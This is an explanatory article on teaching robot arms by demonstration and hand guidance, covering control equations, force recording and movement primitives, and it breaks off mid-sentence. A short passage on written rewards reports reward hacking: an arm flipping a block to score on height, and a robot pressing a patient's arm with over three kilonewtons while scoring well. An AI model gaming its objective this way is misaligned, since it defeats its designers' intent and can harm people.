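# Teaching Robot Arms by Demonstration and Physical Guidance as a Way to Specify Human Intent

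## How people teach robot arms by hand, and what the robot should learn

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a robot a task through examples of someone doing it, instead of through written code. In its most direct form, kinesthetic teaching, a person moves a robot arm through the task by hand while sensors in the arm record the motion. Factories have taught machines in roughly this way since the late 1960s, and for a long time the machines only had to repeat what they had recorded. Researchers now want robots to achieve what the teacher wanted in scenes the teacher never showed them. That requires some account of how a guided motion relates to the teacher's intent, meaning the result the teacher wants and the conditions that must hold along the way.

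*A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2024) describes the two usual alternatives to demonstration, both of which need an engineer. The engineer can program the movements in a robot programming language, but then has to rewrite them whenever the task or the surroundings change. The engineer can also write down a mathematical objective and let an optimiser compute the movements. This copes better with change, but formulating the objective still takes an expert. Barekatain and colleagues say that demonstration spares the teacher this work and also generalises flexibly. It is easy to believe that demonstration saves work, but how well it generalises depends on what the robot extracts from the demonstration, and researchers disagree about that.

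### The arm and the three ways to demonstrate

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. The gripper, hand or tool at the end of the chain is called the end-effector. There are usually six or seven joints. Six are enough to put the end-effector at any position and angle within reach, and a seventh lets the elbow swing while the end-effector stays still. A sensor in each joint measures its angle, and the controller uses these angles to calculate where the end-effector is. A motion can therefore be described as a sequence of joint angles, which applies only to that model of arm, or as a path of the end-effector through the room, which a different arm could in principle follow.

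An arm that records only its joint sensor readings has no information about the objects around it. In *Robot Programming*, Lozano-Perez (1983) works through the assembly of a pump from parts on a conveyor belt, which also requires cameras to find the parts, touch sensors in the fingers and a force sensor at the wrist.

People demonstrate tasks to such an arm in three ways. One is kinesthetic teaching, in which the motors support the arm's weight so that a person can move it by hand while the system records joint angles, end-effector positions and gripper commands (*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, 2026). The method needs no equipment beyond the robot, but the teacher must be strong enough to move the arm and willing to stand within its reach. The recording also includes the unevenness of the teacher's pushing. Kinesthetic teaching is the most common method in assembly work, accounting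 for 41% of reported cases according to a count cited in *ATG-MoE* (2026).

In teleoperation, the teacher controls the robot through a device, such as a joystick, a phone, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm whose movements the robot copies. This takes more equipment and some practice. But because nobody is pressing on the arm, its force readings reflect only its contact with objects, so Barekatain and colleagues recommend teleoperation for jobs such as fitting a peg into a tight hole.

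In the remaining method, passive observation, the person does the task with their own hands while cameras or a motion-capture suit record it (*Human-to-Robot Interaction*, 2026). This is the easiest method for the teacher but the hardest for the robot to learn from, because human and robot arms differ in length, joints and grip. Software has to work out which robot movement corresponds to which human one, which roboticists call the correspondence problem. Kinesthetic teaching largely avoids this problem because the robot's own arm has already made the motion.

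Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, compared hand guidance with two kinds of teleoperation, a joystick and hand gestures in the air. Eight people taught an arm to pick up a peg, touch a probe to a measurement point and wrap a cable, and the robot then replayed each recording, normally at least three times. Hand guidance was the quickest method on every task. An average cable demonstration took 24 seconds by hand, 65 by joystick and 75 by gesture. Success rates differed less. Replays of cable wrapping worked 58% of the time with hand guidance and 53% with the joystick, while on the simple peg task the joystick did better, with 99% against 88%. Eight participants are too few to tell whether differences in success rate of that size are real, but the roughly threefold difference in time is unlikely to be chance. All eight participants named hand guidance as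 the easiest method.

Vanc and colleagues set out to test only replay. The robot replayed each recording in the arrangement the person had made it for, and when the arrangement changed too much, the person demonstrated again. A robot in a home or a small workshop would have to handle such changes without a second demonstration.

### One path past a laptop

Suppose a teacher wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee along a desk to a coaster at the far end, with an open laptop in the way. The teacher closes the gripper on the cup, leads the arm in a curve around the laptop, lowers the cup onto the coaster and lets go. Similar tasks appear in the research. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), an arm brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet, and in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a simulated seven-joint arm carries coffee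 past a laptop and a person.

After the demonstration, the arm has stored one path, an ordered list of joint angles with the times at which the gripper closed and opened. The teacher had in mind far less detail than this, but also some requirements that aren't recorded in the path. The cup should end up on the coaster, stay upright on the way, and keep a safe distance from the laptop. Beyond that, the teacher hardly cares about the exact height of the cup, the angle of the elbow or the width of the curve. Merker and colleagues also put an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on their table, none of which affects how the arm should carry coffee.

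The path is a motion. The cup on the coaster is a goal, which describes how things should be at the end. The upright cup and the clear distance are constraints, which must hold the whole way. A robot can reach the goal and still break a constraint, for instance by spilling half the cup over the keyboard on the way to the coaster. Countless other motions would have met the goal and both constraints as well as the teacher's did.

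Copying the path works as long as nothing moves. If someone moves the cup ten centimetres to the left, the gripper closes on air and the arm follows the rest of the path without the cup. If the coaster moves, the arm sets the cup down where the coaster used to be. Moving the laptop under the recorded path is worse, because the arm carries the cup over the keyboard but still places it on the coaster, so a check on whether the cup arrived would count the run as a success. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers this case, with a robot that has to carry coffee across a table after the laptop has moved. The person in the example pushes the arm away from the laptop because they care about its distance from the laptop, wherever the laptop is.

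### From replay to the question of what to imitate

Early industrial robots avoided these failures because nothing in front of them moved. The best-known case of hand-guided replay comes from Trallfa, a Norwegian wheelbarrow factory that struggled to hire spray painters. The engineer Ole Molaug developed a painting robot there in 1966, according to *Success story* (Marshall and Bredin, 2008), a history of the robot maker ABB. Andreassen, in *A robotic success from Jæren*, dates the first finished prototype to 1967. A skilled painter made the movements, and the machine recorded them on magnetic tape so that it could repeat them as often as needed. The Swedish company Gustavsberg bought one in 1969 to enamel bathtubs and used it for twenty years.

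Painting suited the method unusually well. Bathtubs are alike and arrive in the same place, and the sweep of the spray gun is almost all of the skill, so an accurate copy of the motion also captures what the painter was trying to do. When a robot carries coffee past a laptop, the objects and their positions can vary, and the motion is only part of what it has to learn.

In 1983, Lozano-Perez described "guiding", also known in industry as lead-through programming, as the earliest and most widespread way to program a robot. In the common version, the worker moved the arm to each important position, by hand or with a push-button control box, stored the joint angles there and added signals such as "close the gripper". Workers recorded the complete trajectory mainly for spray painting. Lozano-Perez liked the method's immediacy but was blunt about its limits. The worker could specify only one fixed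 sequence, without loops, conditions or computation, and the method made little use of sensors. Factories compensated by building feeders and fixtures that delivered every part to a known spot.

Some commercial systems of the time could already move the arm until it touched an object and then carry out the taught motions relative to the object's position. Lozano-Perez also described task-level programming, in which the user would state where objects should end up and the computer would work out the motions. This approach was still in the laboratory, but it shows that the choice between showing a motion and stating a goal is as old as the research field. To plan the motions, the computer needed a complete geometric model of the robot and its surroundings.

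Programming by demonstration developed in the 1980s as a way to make robots do more than replay a recorded motion. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration*, trace its move from copying single demonstrations to generalising across several, and treat what to imitate and how to imitate as its central questions. In their opening example, a robot learns to move a chess queen forward. The teacher guides the move several times, starting with the hand in a different place each time. The approach to the piece varies between demonstrations, but the motion near the pieces stays much the same, so the robot takes that part as what to imitate. How to imitate is then the problem of finding joint movements that reproduce that part from a new starting position, within the limits of the robot's body.

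Billard and colleagues proposed a "metric of imitation", a set of weights for how much each component of the skill matters, and described it as a quantitative expression of the user's intentions. If the coffee cup stays upright in five demonstrations while its height varies, uprightness gets a large weight and height a small one. The laptop is harder because, if it never moves, the demonstrations don't show whether the robot should avoid the laptop or that part of the desk.

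### Features, rewards and policies

Later work has a standard vocabulary for this. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour. Merker and colleagues use four for the coffee task: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how closely the hand's vertical axis lines up with true vertical, which stands for the uprightness of the cup. A reward function combines the features into a score. In its usual form it is a weighted sum,

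reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + … ,

added up over every moment of the trajectory. The features describe what happened and the weights say how much anyone cares. Losey and colleagues assume that the person has such weights in mind and that the robot has no direct access to them.

A small invented example shows how changing the weights can change which path is best, even when the scene stays the same. Suppose each path is scored from 0 to 1 on two features, distance from the laptop and uprightness of the cup, averaged over the path. A direct path passes close to the laptop but keeps the cup perfectly level (distance 0.2, uprightness 1.0). A detour stays well clear of the laptop but tilts the cup a little (distance 0.8, uprightness 0.9). With weights of 0.6 on distance and 0.8 on uprightness, the direct path scores 0.92 and the detour 1.20, so the robot should take the detour. With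 weights of 0.1 and 0.99, the scores are about 1.01 and 0.97, so the robot should take the direct path.

The example also shows a weakness of weighted sums. More of one feature can make up for less of another, but a teacher who thinks "never over the keyboard" has no such trade-off in mind. A weighted sum can approximate a constraint with a very large weight or a steep penalty, but somebody has to know that the constraint exists.

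A policy is the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. For example, a policy might move the arm right when the camera shows the laptop ahead and to the left. A reward function ranks outcomes but doesn't specify how to achieve them, so a robot that has one still needs planning or trial and error to arrive at a policy. A robot can also learn a policy directly from demonstrations, without anyone writing down or inferring a reward. Pure replay is about the most limited policy possible, because the robot's next action depends only on how much time has passed.

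### Why people show instead of writing it down

Typing in the weights instead of demonstrating the task is risky, even with only four features, because written rewards have often gone wrong. In an example from the AI company DeepMind (2020), designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised that face and earned the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. Often the system has optimised the objective exactly as written, but the objective didn't capture what its designers meant. The same mistake is possible in the coffee task. The uprightness feature listed above measures the tilt of the hand, so if the cup slips and tips inside the gripper, the score stays perfect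 even though the coffee spills.

Language models now write rewards too, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model proposes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it, and revises the reward after examining the result. These rewards typically far outperform human-written ones, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that the robot does what people intended. A robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the trained robots. Their ratings agreed closely on whether a robot had completed its task (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether it had done so in the way they expected (0.54). Two raters are a tiny sample, but a similar pattern is plausible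 for the cup, since anyone can see whether it reached the coaster but people will differ over how close to a laptop is too close.

Showing a task seems easier than writing down a goal because the teacher does not have to list the requirements, and a written goal omits any that its author forgot. A person carrying a cup keeps it level without thinking, so the recording includes the level cup even if the person could not have named it as a requirement. Vanc and colleagues likewise start from the observation that people can often show a task more easily than they can describe it in code. But the recording also includes the angle of the elbow, and nothing in the recording marks the level cup as intended and the elbow angle as incidental. Merker and colleagues point out that teachers also attend to some features while neglecting others.

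Researchers have proposed four ways to deal with that mixture. The first is to treat the demonstration as a motion and adapt the recorded curve to a new cup position or a new coaster. The second is to treat it as evidence of a goal and use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward function that best explains why the teacher moved the arm that way. The third is to learn while the robot is acting. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) interpret a person's push on the arm as information about how the robot should be doing the task. The fourth is to state goals and constraints separately and use demonstration only for the movement. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that language can convey abstract ideas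 and conditions that are hard to demonstrate physically, which supports this approach.

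## What the arm records while a person guides it

All of these approaches start from the data the arm records while a person moves it. Someone watching the coffee lesson sees the teacher steer the cup around the laptop, hold it firmly enough and set it down gently. The recorded data usually capture the steering well but the firmness and gentleness poorly, partly because of how engineers make the arm movable.

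### Making a heavy arm easy to move

Kinesthetic teaching usually relies on gravity compensation, in which the motors support the arm's weight without holding it in place. Under normal control, the motors hold the arm's position and resist a person who pulls on it. If they were switched off, the arm would fall. With gravity compensation, the controller reads the joint angles, uses a model of the arm's masses to calculate the torque gravity exerts on each joint, and has the motors apply an equal torque in the opposite direction. It repeats the calculation continuously, because a stretched-out arm loads the shoulder more than a folded one. The person can then move the arm easily, and it stays roughly where they leave it.

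The equation of motion shows what this does for the teacher and what it doesn't do. Tuma, Monetti and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support*, give it in a form that amounts to

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ_motor + τ_hand.

Here q is the list of joint angles, and q̇ and q̈ are their velocities and accelerations. M(q) is the arm's inertia, C(q, q̇)q̇ covers the forces that moving links exert on one another, and g(q) is the turning force of gravity. The right side is the sum of the turning forces from the motors and from the person's hand. Gravity compensation sets τ_motor equal to g(q), so those two terms cancel and the teacher doesn't have to hold the arm up. The hand still has to supply everything else on the left, which is mostly M(q)q̈, the turning force needed to speed up and slow down the arm's mass.

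How much this matters depends on the speed of the task. Tuma and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot maker KUKA, had 16 people move a tool back and forth between two boxes 60 centimetres apart, in time with a metronome. In 30 seconds, people used 222 joules on average with gravity compensation alone, and about 184 with a controller that detected their push and added motor power in the same direction. When they carefully traced a rectangle, they used about 21 joules in both modes. Carrying a full cup of coffee is more like the tracing, so plain gravity compensation should be good enough for it, although a teacher who repeats the job a hundred times will still get tired.

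### Impedance and admittance

Gravity compensation only cancels the arm's weight. Two other methods set how force and motion relate when a person or an object pushes on the arm.

Impedance control turns an error in motion into a force. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, write it for the fingertip of a robot hand as

F = k_p(x_d − x) − k_v ẋ,

where x_d is the desired position, x the actual position and ẋ the velocity. The stiffness k_p works like a spring stretched between where the fingertip is and where it should be, and the damping k_v resists fast motion. A stiff spring suits a robot that is working alone. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, set the stiffness of their arm to 3,000 newtons per metre, so pushing it one centimetre off course takes about 30 newtons, the weight of a three-kilogram bag. A weak spring suits teaching. Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025),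 in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²*, make their arm guidable by adding gravity compensation and turning both stiffness and damping down very low.

Admittance control works in the opposite direction and turns an applied force into a motion. The controller measures or estimates the force of the hand, calculates how an imaginary object would move under that force, and drives the arm along with it. Johannsmeier and Narang use the standard equation

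ẍ = M⁻¹(f − Dẋ − Kx̃).

In this equation, f is the force that the person applies, ẋ and ẍ are the commanded velocity and acceleration of the end-effector, and x̃ is its displacement from a reference position. M, D and K are the mass, damping and stiffness of the imaginary object, which the engineer chooses. For hand guidance, K is zero, because a spring would pull the arm back as soon as the person let go. *A Unified Dynamic Force Guidance Framework for Performance-Optimized Kinesthetic Teaching* (2026) also sets K to zero. A matching equation covers rotation, with torque in place of force.

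Johannsmeier and Narang chose a mass of 1 kilogram and a damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre, regardless of the arm's real mass. With those values, a steady push of 10 newtons produces a steady speed of 10/100, or 0.1 metres per second. Because the damping is large compared with the mass, the commanded speed follows the push within a few hundredths of a second and drops just as quickly when the push ends. The teacher's force in effect sets the arm's speed, which makes the arm easy to stop in an exact place.

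All this requires a value for f. A force sensor at the wrist can measure it, but Tuma and colleagues consider such sensors expensive relative to the arm. The alternative is to use torque sensors in the joints. Software subtracts the torques that the arm's own weight and motion should produce and attributes the rest to outside forces.

That remainder includes anything missing from the model. Suppose the arm is holding a 400-gram mug of coffee and nobody has entered its weight. The software registers a downward push of about 4 newtons, and with the damping above, the arm would sink at about 4 centimetres per second with nobody touching it. Tuma and colleagues leave the vertical part of the estimate out of their motor assistance because small errors in gravity compensation have the same effect. Johannsmeier and Narang acknowledge that their estimate cannot separate the force of the hand from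 that of an object the arm is touching.

### Whole trajectories and keyframes

While the teacher moves the arm, the software records the arm's state at regular intervals. Ajanović and colleagues store the position and orientation of the end-effector, the state of the gripper and the time. At ten samples a second, a 20-second coffee demonstration would produce a table of 200 rows.

The alternative is to store only the moments the teacher picks, called keyframes, and let software fill in the motion between them. The teacher moves the arm to a position, says something like "record frame", then moves it to the next position and repeats the command. For the coffee task, a teacher might record the gripper around the cup, the cup lifted off the desk, the cup above the coaster, and the cup on the coaster. The software would join these with a smooth curve that passes over the laptop, because none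 of the four keyframes marks a way around it.

In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) asked 34 students without robotics experience to teach a humanoid robot's seven-joint arm, both by recording whole trajectories and by recording separate positions, called keyframes. Some skills had a physical goal, such as putting a block through a hole without touching the blocks around it. Teachers using keyframes often left out the positions that would have taken the arm around an obstacle, and added them only after seeing the robot collide with it. With whole trajectories, 16 of the 34 taught their goal-directed skill with complete success, compared with 9 using keyframes. Practice may explain part of that gap, because people rehearsed more before recording a trajectory, when they could not pause to think.

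Keyframes also lose timing. The software in this experiment assumed a constant average speed between frames, and some participants tried to slow the robot down by recording many frames very close together. But keyframes leave out the jitter that Barekatain and colleagues list as a persistent weakness of hand-guided data. Two animation experts also rated gestures such as a salute closer to perfect when taught with keyframes.

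A teacher records a keyframe at each position they consider important, so a set of keyframes is a rough list of what they had in mind at the time. A trajectory also captures unthinking choices, such as the detour around the laptop, but it doesn't show which choices were deliberate. Akgun and colleagues proposed a hybrid mode that combines the two formats. The teacher says "go here" for a single position and "like this" before a stretch of motion that the robot should follow closely. They tried it in a pilot study with three users and demonstrated it at a 2011 conference, where visitors seemed to find it intuitive, but they left a proper experiment to later work.

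Ajanović and colleagues also use key points to split a long job into pieces. Their robot had to lift a milk carton out of a box from above, put it on a table, grasp it again from the side and push it onto a shelf. The teacher records each piece in full and sets a key point where it ends. Before demonstrating the next piece, the teacher can have the robot perform the earlier ones. If the placing goes wrong, the teacher can redo it without repeating the lift.

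### The force that goes missing

A robot's joint sensors store the same angles whether a person presses its fingertip lightly or hard against a table, because the table doesn't give way and the fingertip stays in the same place. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason a recording of positions cannot reproduce a task that depends on force. On replay, the controller moves the fingertip to the recorded position, where it touches the table. The position error is then zero, so the force is also zero under the impedance equation.

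An ordinary two-fingered gripper can lift the coffee cup even though the recording doesn't include how hard to squeeze. The file contains the command "close", and the gripper squeezes with a force that an engineer chose beforehand. If the teacher instead bends a robot hand's fingers around the cup, the replayed fingers would only rest against it, and the arm would rise without the cup.

The missing force is also a problem for behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to output the action the demonstrator took in the same situation. During hand guidance the robot takes no such action, because its motors are only holding up its own weight. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) therefore reset the scene after each demonstration, replayed the recorded positions as targets and stored the commands this required. Replay worked for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. Pressing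 the pump of a bottle of hand sanitiser was harder, because the pump's resistance could stop the arm short of its target.

Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so they measured how far the first replay had fallen short and added a correction to the commands for a second replay, which doubled the replay time. Policies trained on the hand-guided data did best on the drawer and the glass, but even with the correction they did worse on the pump than policies trained on teleoperation data.

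If the hand does have force sensors, a better solution is to move the target. An impedance controller pushes towards a position that it cannot reach, so a target slightly inside the object produces a steady pressure on the surface. Chen and colleagues calculate that target as

x_f = x_o + k_f f,

where x_o is the fingertip position that the robot recorded, f is the force that the finger exerted on the object, and k_f is a constant that they tuned by hand to 0.0045. With positions in metres and forces in newtons, a press of 2 newtons puts the target 9 millimetres below the surface. Their controller has a stiffness of 310, so the resulting force would be about 2.8 newtons. That is more than the teacher applied, and friction in the finger may account for some of the difference.

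The sensors have to measure the robot's contact with an object without also picking up force from the teacher's hand. Chen and colleagues mounted them at the base of each fingertip, so that the operator could hold the finger above the sensor without affecting the reading. This placement removes the ambiguity that Johannsmeier and Narang found in joint-torque estimates, though only for the fingertips. It also weakens the argument that teleoperation should be used whenever force matters because it keeps the teacher's hand off the arm.

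Chen and colleagues tested the correction on six tasks, including flipping a box, picking up a thin battery and opening an earphone case, and ran each policy from 30 starting arrangements. Policies trained on the shifted targets succeeded 76% of the time on average, while those trained on the recorded positions almost never did. The latter mostly moved the fingers to the object without pressing on it. One of them unscrewed a nut in 23 of 30 trials by pushing on its corners, but it never gripped the nut to take it off.

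Chen and colleagues also varied k_f until replays failed, and found that every task tolerated a range of values. The robot therefore doesn't have to copy the teacher's force exactly. But one demonstration records only one force, and doesn't show how much more or less would have been acceptable. Similarly, a single path around the laptop doesn't show how much closer the cup could have gone.

*KineDex* (Zhang, Yuan et al., 2025) extends the idea to a whole five-fingered hand. The operator slips four fingers through straps on the back of the robot's fingers and moves the robot's thumb with the other hand. Each robot fingertip has 120 points that sense touch. The policy receives camera images, touch readings and joint positions, and outputs target joint positions and the force each fingertip should exert. The controller then shifts the targets into the object in proportion to that force.

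Zhang and colleagues tested nine tasks with 20 trials each and reached an average success rate of 74.4%. With force control switched off during execution, the average fell to 16.7%:

| Task | With force control | Without force control |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a paper cup | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Picking up a bottle | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Picking up a raw egg | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Tightening a nut | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
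| Twisting off a cap | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Inserting pegs | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pressing a syringe | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plugging in a charger | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Squeezing toothpaste | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

More than half of the successes without force control came from the paper cup, which is so light that contact alone often holds it. The bottle weighed about 200 grams, and the hand failed to carry it every time. A cup full of coffee would probably behave more like the bottle.

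Touch also helped the teacher. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with teleoperation through a virtual-reality headset that tracked the operator's hand. Operators completed 98 of 100 demonstrations across five tasks by guiding the robot hand directly, and 39 of 100 by teleoperation. The two methods did almost equally well on the bottle, with 20 and 19 successes out of 20, but nobody plugged in the charger by teleoperation. Operators who could not feel the paper cup often crushed it. Demonstrations by direct guidance took about half as long as teleoperation for the syringe and less than a third as long for the bottle.

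These figures are not conclusive evidence against teleoperation in general, because the headset gave the operator no sense of touch. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (Tsuji, Kato and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which the operator moves one robot, a second robot copies it, and motors pass the contact forces back to the operator's hand. Such a system can record position and force together, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one in their comparison.

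### The teacher in the camera images

A policy that has to find a cup on a desk needs camera images, and images recorded during hand guidance also show the teacher, who is absent when the robot later works alone. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the demonstrations and the situations the robot later encounters. Here the teaching method causes the shift, even if the cup, the coaster and the laptop have not moved.

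When Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on the original images, which still showed the operator, it failed in all 180 trials, and the robot moved in ways that made no sense for the task. A plausible explanation is that the policy learned to rely on the operator's hand to predict where the robot should go next, so it could not choose sensible movements when the hand was absent.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by recording twice. In the first pass, the teacher guides the robot by hand while it records positions and forces. They then put the object back and let the robot replay the task alone while a camera on its wrist records images, so the training images match what the robot will see later. *Ark* (2025), an open-source software framework for robot learning, offers replay for the same purpose. The method works only if the replay succeeds, which is another reason to record force.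 Someone must also restore the starting arrangement each time, and Zhang and colleagues judge the method infeasible for long tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' own solution is to remove the operator from the images. One image model marks the operator's body in each frame, and a second fills the marked areas with a guess at the background. The guesses are imperfect but were good enough for the results above. They expect the method to work less well when the operator hides more of the scene. In the coffee task, for example, an arm reaching across the desk could cover the laptop for most of the demonstration, and the filled-in pixels would then not reliably show where the laptop was.

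A simpler option is to keep the teacher out of view. Johannsmeier and Narang mounted both cameras on the robot's wrist and had the operator guide the arm from above, with both hands outside the picture. This works for fitting a part into a slot directly below the gripper. But a wrist camera may not show a laptop off to one side, and an external camera that did would probably also show the teacher.

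### Motions that the robot cannot repeat

Hand guidance guarantees that the arm can reach every recorded position, because it has already been there. *DexDirect* (2026), which describes a system where the teacher leads the arm by a wrist handle, lists this as one of the method's strengths. But the robot may not be able to reach those positions at the recorded speed, because a person can jerk a floating arm sideways faster than the controller will later move it.

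The system that Johannsmeier and Narang built illustrates the problem. Their policy issues ten commands a second, and for most of their tasks each command can move the end-effector by at most 1 centimetre along each axis, which limits its speed to 0.1 metres per second along that axis. If a teacher moved the arm at half a metre per second along one axis, each tenth of a second of the recording would contain a movement five times as large as any the policy could output.

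PAKT limits the arm's movements while the person is guiding it. Trimming oversized movements afterwards doesn't help, because the file would then pair a 1-centimetre command with the result of a 5-centimetre movement, and a policy trained on it would learn the wrong consequences for its actions. In PAKT, the admittance equation converts the force of the hand into a motion, and a filter caps that motion's velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An impedance controller then moves the arm. When the policy controls the arm, its commands go through the same filter and controller. If a teacher pushes too hard, the arm doesn't go any faster, and the stored action is the one that moved it.

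Johannsmeier and Narang compared hand guidance with a 3D mouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to steer the arm. They ran both through the same controller on four jobs: inserting a peg, inserting a memory module, and fitting each of two parts into a tray for data-centre computers. For each job, the operator gave 20 demonstrations. The robot then practised by reinforcement learning, with a camera-based test of success as its reward, and the operator took over whenever it went wrong. Hand guidance cut the time for the initial demonstrations by 8% to 22% and cumulative interventions during training by 34% to 64%. The finished policies were about equally fast with either method and succeeded in at least 98% of trials.

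The evidence behind these percentages is thin. One trained operator, who knew which device was in use, did all the teaching. Training results also vary with the random numbers used at the start, and only the memory-module task was repeated, with five random seeds. Interventions on that task fell by 36%. The largest reduction, 64% for the peg, comes from a single training run with each device.

The comparison also does not test the motion limits. Hand guidance and the 3D mouse were under the same limits, so the savings come from the choice of device. Johannsmeier and Narang did not log how often the operator hit the limits or train a policy on hand guidance without them. Keeping a demonstration within the robot's abilities makes sense in theory, but how much it improves the resulting policy is still unknown.

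## The view that a demonstration supplies a motion to adapt

The simplest way to reuse a recorded path in a changed scene is to keep its shape and adjust the rest. If the coaster is ten centimetres further away, the robot stretches the path to reach it. Stefan Schaal, Auke Ijspeert, Aude Billard, Sylvain Calinon and Nadia Figueroa have built methods on this idea. The idea centres on movement primitives, which are compact formulas for a motion that a robot can adapt to new start and end points. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) surveys more than 700 papers on them.

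The case for this approach is that people are willing to demonstrate only a little. In *Learning the Nonlinear Multivariate Dynamics of Motion of Robotic Manipulators*, Gribovskaya, Khansari Zadeh and Billard observe that a person gives only a few demonstrations, which cannot cover every situation the robot will face. The method therefore has to supply what the demonstrations leave out. In *Learning Attractor Landscapes for Learning Motor Primitives*, Ijspeert, Nakanishi and Schaal (2002) proposed reshaping a simple controller to match the demonstration instead of learning a policy from scratch, so one demonstration can be enough.

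The result is also small enough for an engineer to inspect, since it consists of a target, a duration and a modest set of numbers that describe the motion's shape. Its small size often lets the engineer prove that the motion will end at the target, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. The proof is useful, but it covers less than a teacher might assume.

### A spring and a force that fades

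A dynamic movement primitive treats each coordinate of the motion as if a damped spring were pulling it towards the goal. The spring alone would produce a plain approach. A learned force pushes the coordinate off that approach and gives the motion the teacher's shape, then fades so that only the spring is left at the end. Ijspeert, Nakanishi and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamical Movement Primitives*, write this as

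τż = α(β(g − y) − z) + f,  τẏ = z.

Here y is the position, g is the goal, z is the velocity multiplied by a time constant τ, and f is the learned force. The constants α and β set the stiffness and damping. With β = α/4, the spring brings y to the goal without overshooting.

The force depends on a phase variable x, which replaces the clock. It starts at 1 and decays towards 0 according to τẋ = −α_x x, where α_x sets the rate of decay. The force is

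f(x) = [Σ Ψᵢ(x)wᵢ / Σ Ψᵢ(x)] · x · (g − y₀).

Each Ψᵢ is a smooth bump that is active during one stretch of the motion, and the weight wᵢ sets the strength of the force during that stretch. The factor x makes the force fade, and (g − y₀), the distance from start to goal, scales it with the size of the movement.

To learn the weights, the software puts the recorded position, velocity and acceleration into the first equation and solves for the force that must have been acting:

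f_target = τ²ÿ − α(β(g − y) − τẏ).

It then directly calculates the weights that best reproduce this force, without trial and error. Each coordinate of the arm has its own spring and weights, but all the coordinates share one phase variable, which keeps them synchronized.

The sideways coordinate of the coffee path, with invented numbers, shows what happens when the target moves. The cup starts at 0, and the coaster, at the far end of the desk, and the laptop's edge are both 20 centimetres to the left. The teacher swings the cup out to 30 centimetres to clear the laptop, then brings it back to 20. Let τ = 1, α = 4 and β = 1. At the widest point the cup has no sideways velocity, and its recorded acceleration is, say, −10, back towards the coaster. The spring contributes 4 × (20 − 30) = −40, so the learned force must be +30. The primitive divides this by the 20 centimetres between start and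 goal, and stores 1.5 per centimetre.

Now someone moves the coaster to 10 centimetres. The stored value gives a force of 1.5 × 10 = 15. With the cup at 15 centimetres, the spring contributes 4 × (10 − 15) = −20, so the acceleration is −5, half of what it was. The acceleration is halved at every other moment too, so the whole sideways motion is half its original size. The cup still reaches the coaster, but it never gets further out than 15 centimetres, so it passes over the keyboard.

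If the coaster is 20 centimetres to the right, the path is mirrored and the cup swings out to the right. If the coaster is straight ahead, (g − y₀) is zero, so the learned force disappears and the cup takes no detour.

Ijspeert and colleagues discuss both effects and offer a variant that replaces (g − y₀) with the size of the original movement, which stays fixed. In the example, the learned force would then keep its full strength, and the widest point would lie between 20 and 30 centimetres, beyond the laptop's edge. But they also show that the fixed force is the wrong choice in another case, where they recorded a handwritten letter "a" and moved its end point. The primitive produced a larger "a" with the scaling factor, but without it a large shift turned the letter into something closer to a "u".

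Scaling can therefore destroy the meaning of a detour, although it preserves the meaning of a letter. A single recording doesn't show which kind of motion the teacher made, so an engineer has to choose the formula that suits the task. Gutierrez and colleagues call generalisation to new targets a weak point of the original equations, and describe a 2009 revision that avoids the sudden large accelerations and adds a term that steers around obstacles. *Learning and generalization of motor skills* (Pastor, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2009) extended the framework to the gripper's orientation and finger positions. The robot learned to pick and place objects and to serve water, and could do both in new situations.

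### What stays the same across demonstrations

A robot that has several demonstrations of a task can compare them. In *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*, Calinon, Guenter and Billard (2007) moved the arms of a small humanoid robot through three tasks, four to seven times each: advancing a chess queen, fetching a bucket and bringing a piece of sugar to the mouth. Their software aligns the recordings in time and fits a few overlapping Gaussians to them. Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution that describes where the hand tends to be during one part of the task.

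Gaussian mixture regression then calculates an expected position and a spread for every moment. For a single Gaussian with mean time μ_t and mean position μ_s, the formulas are

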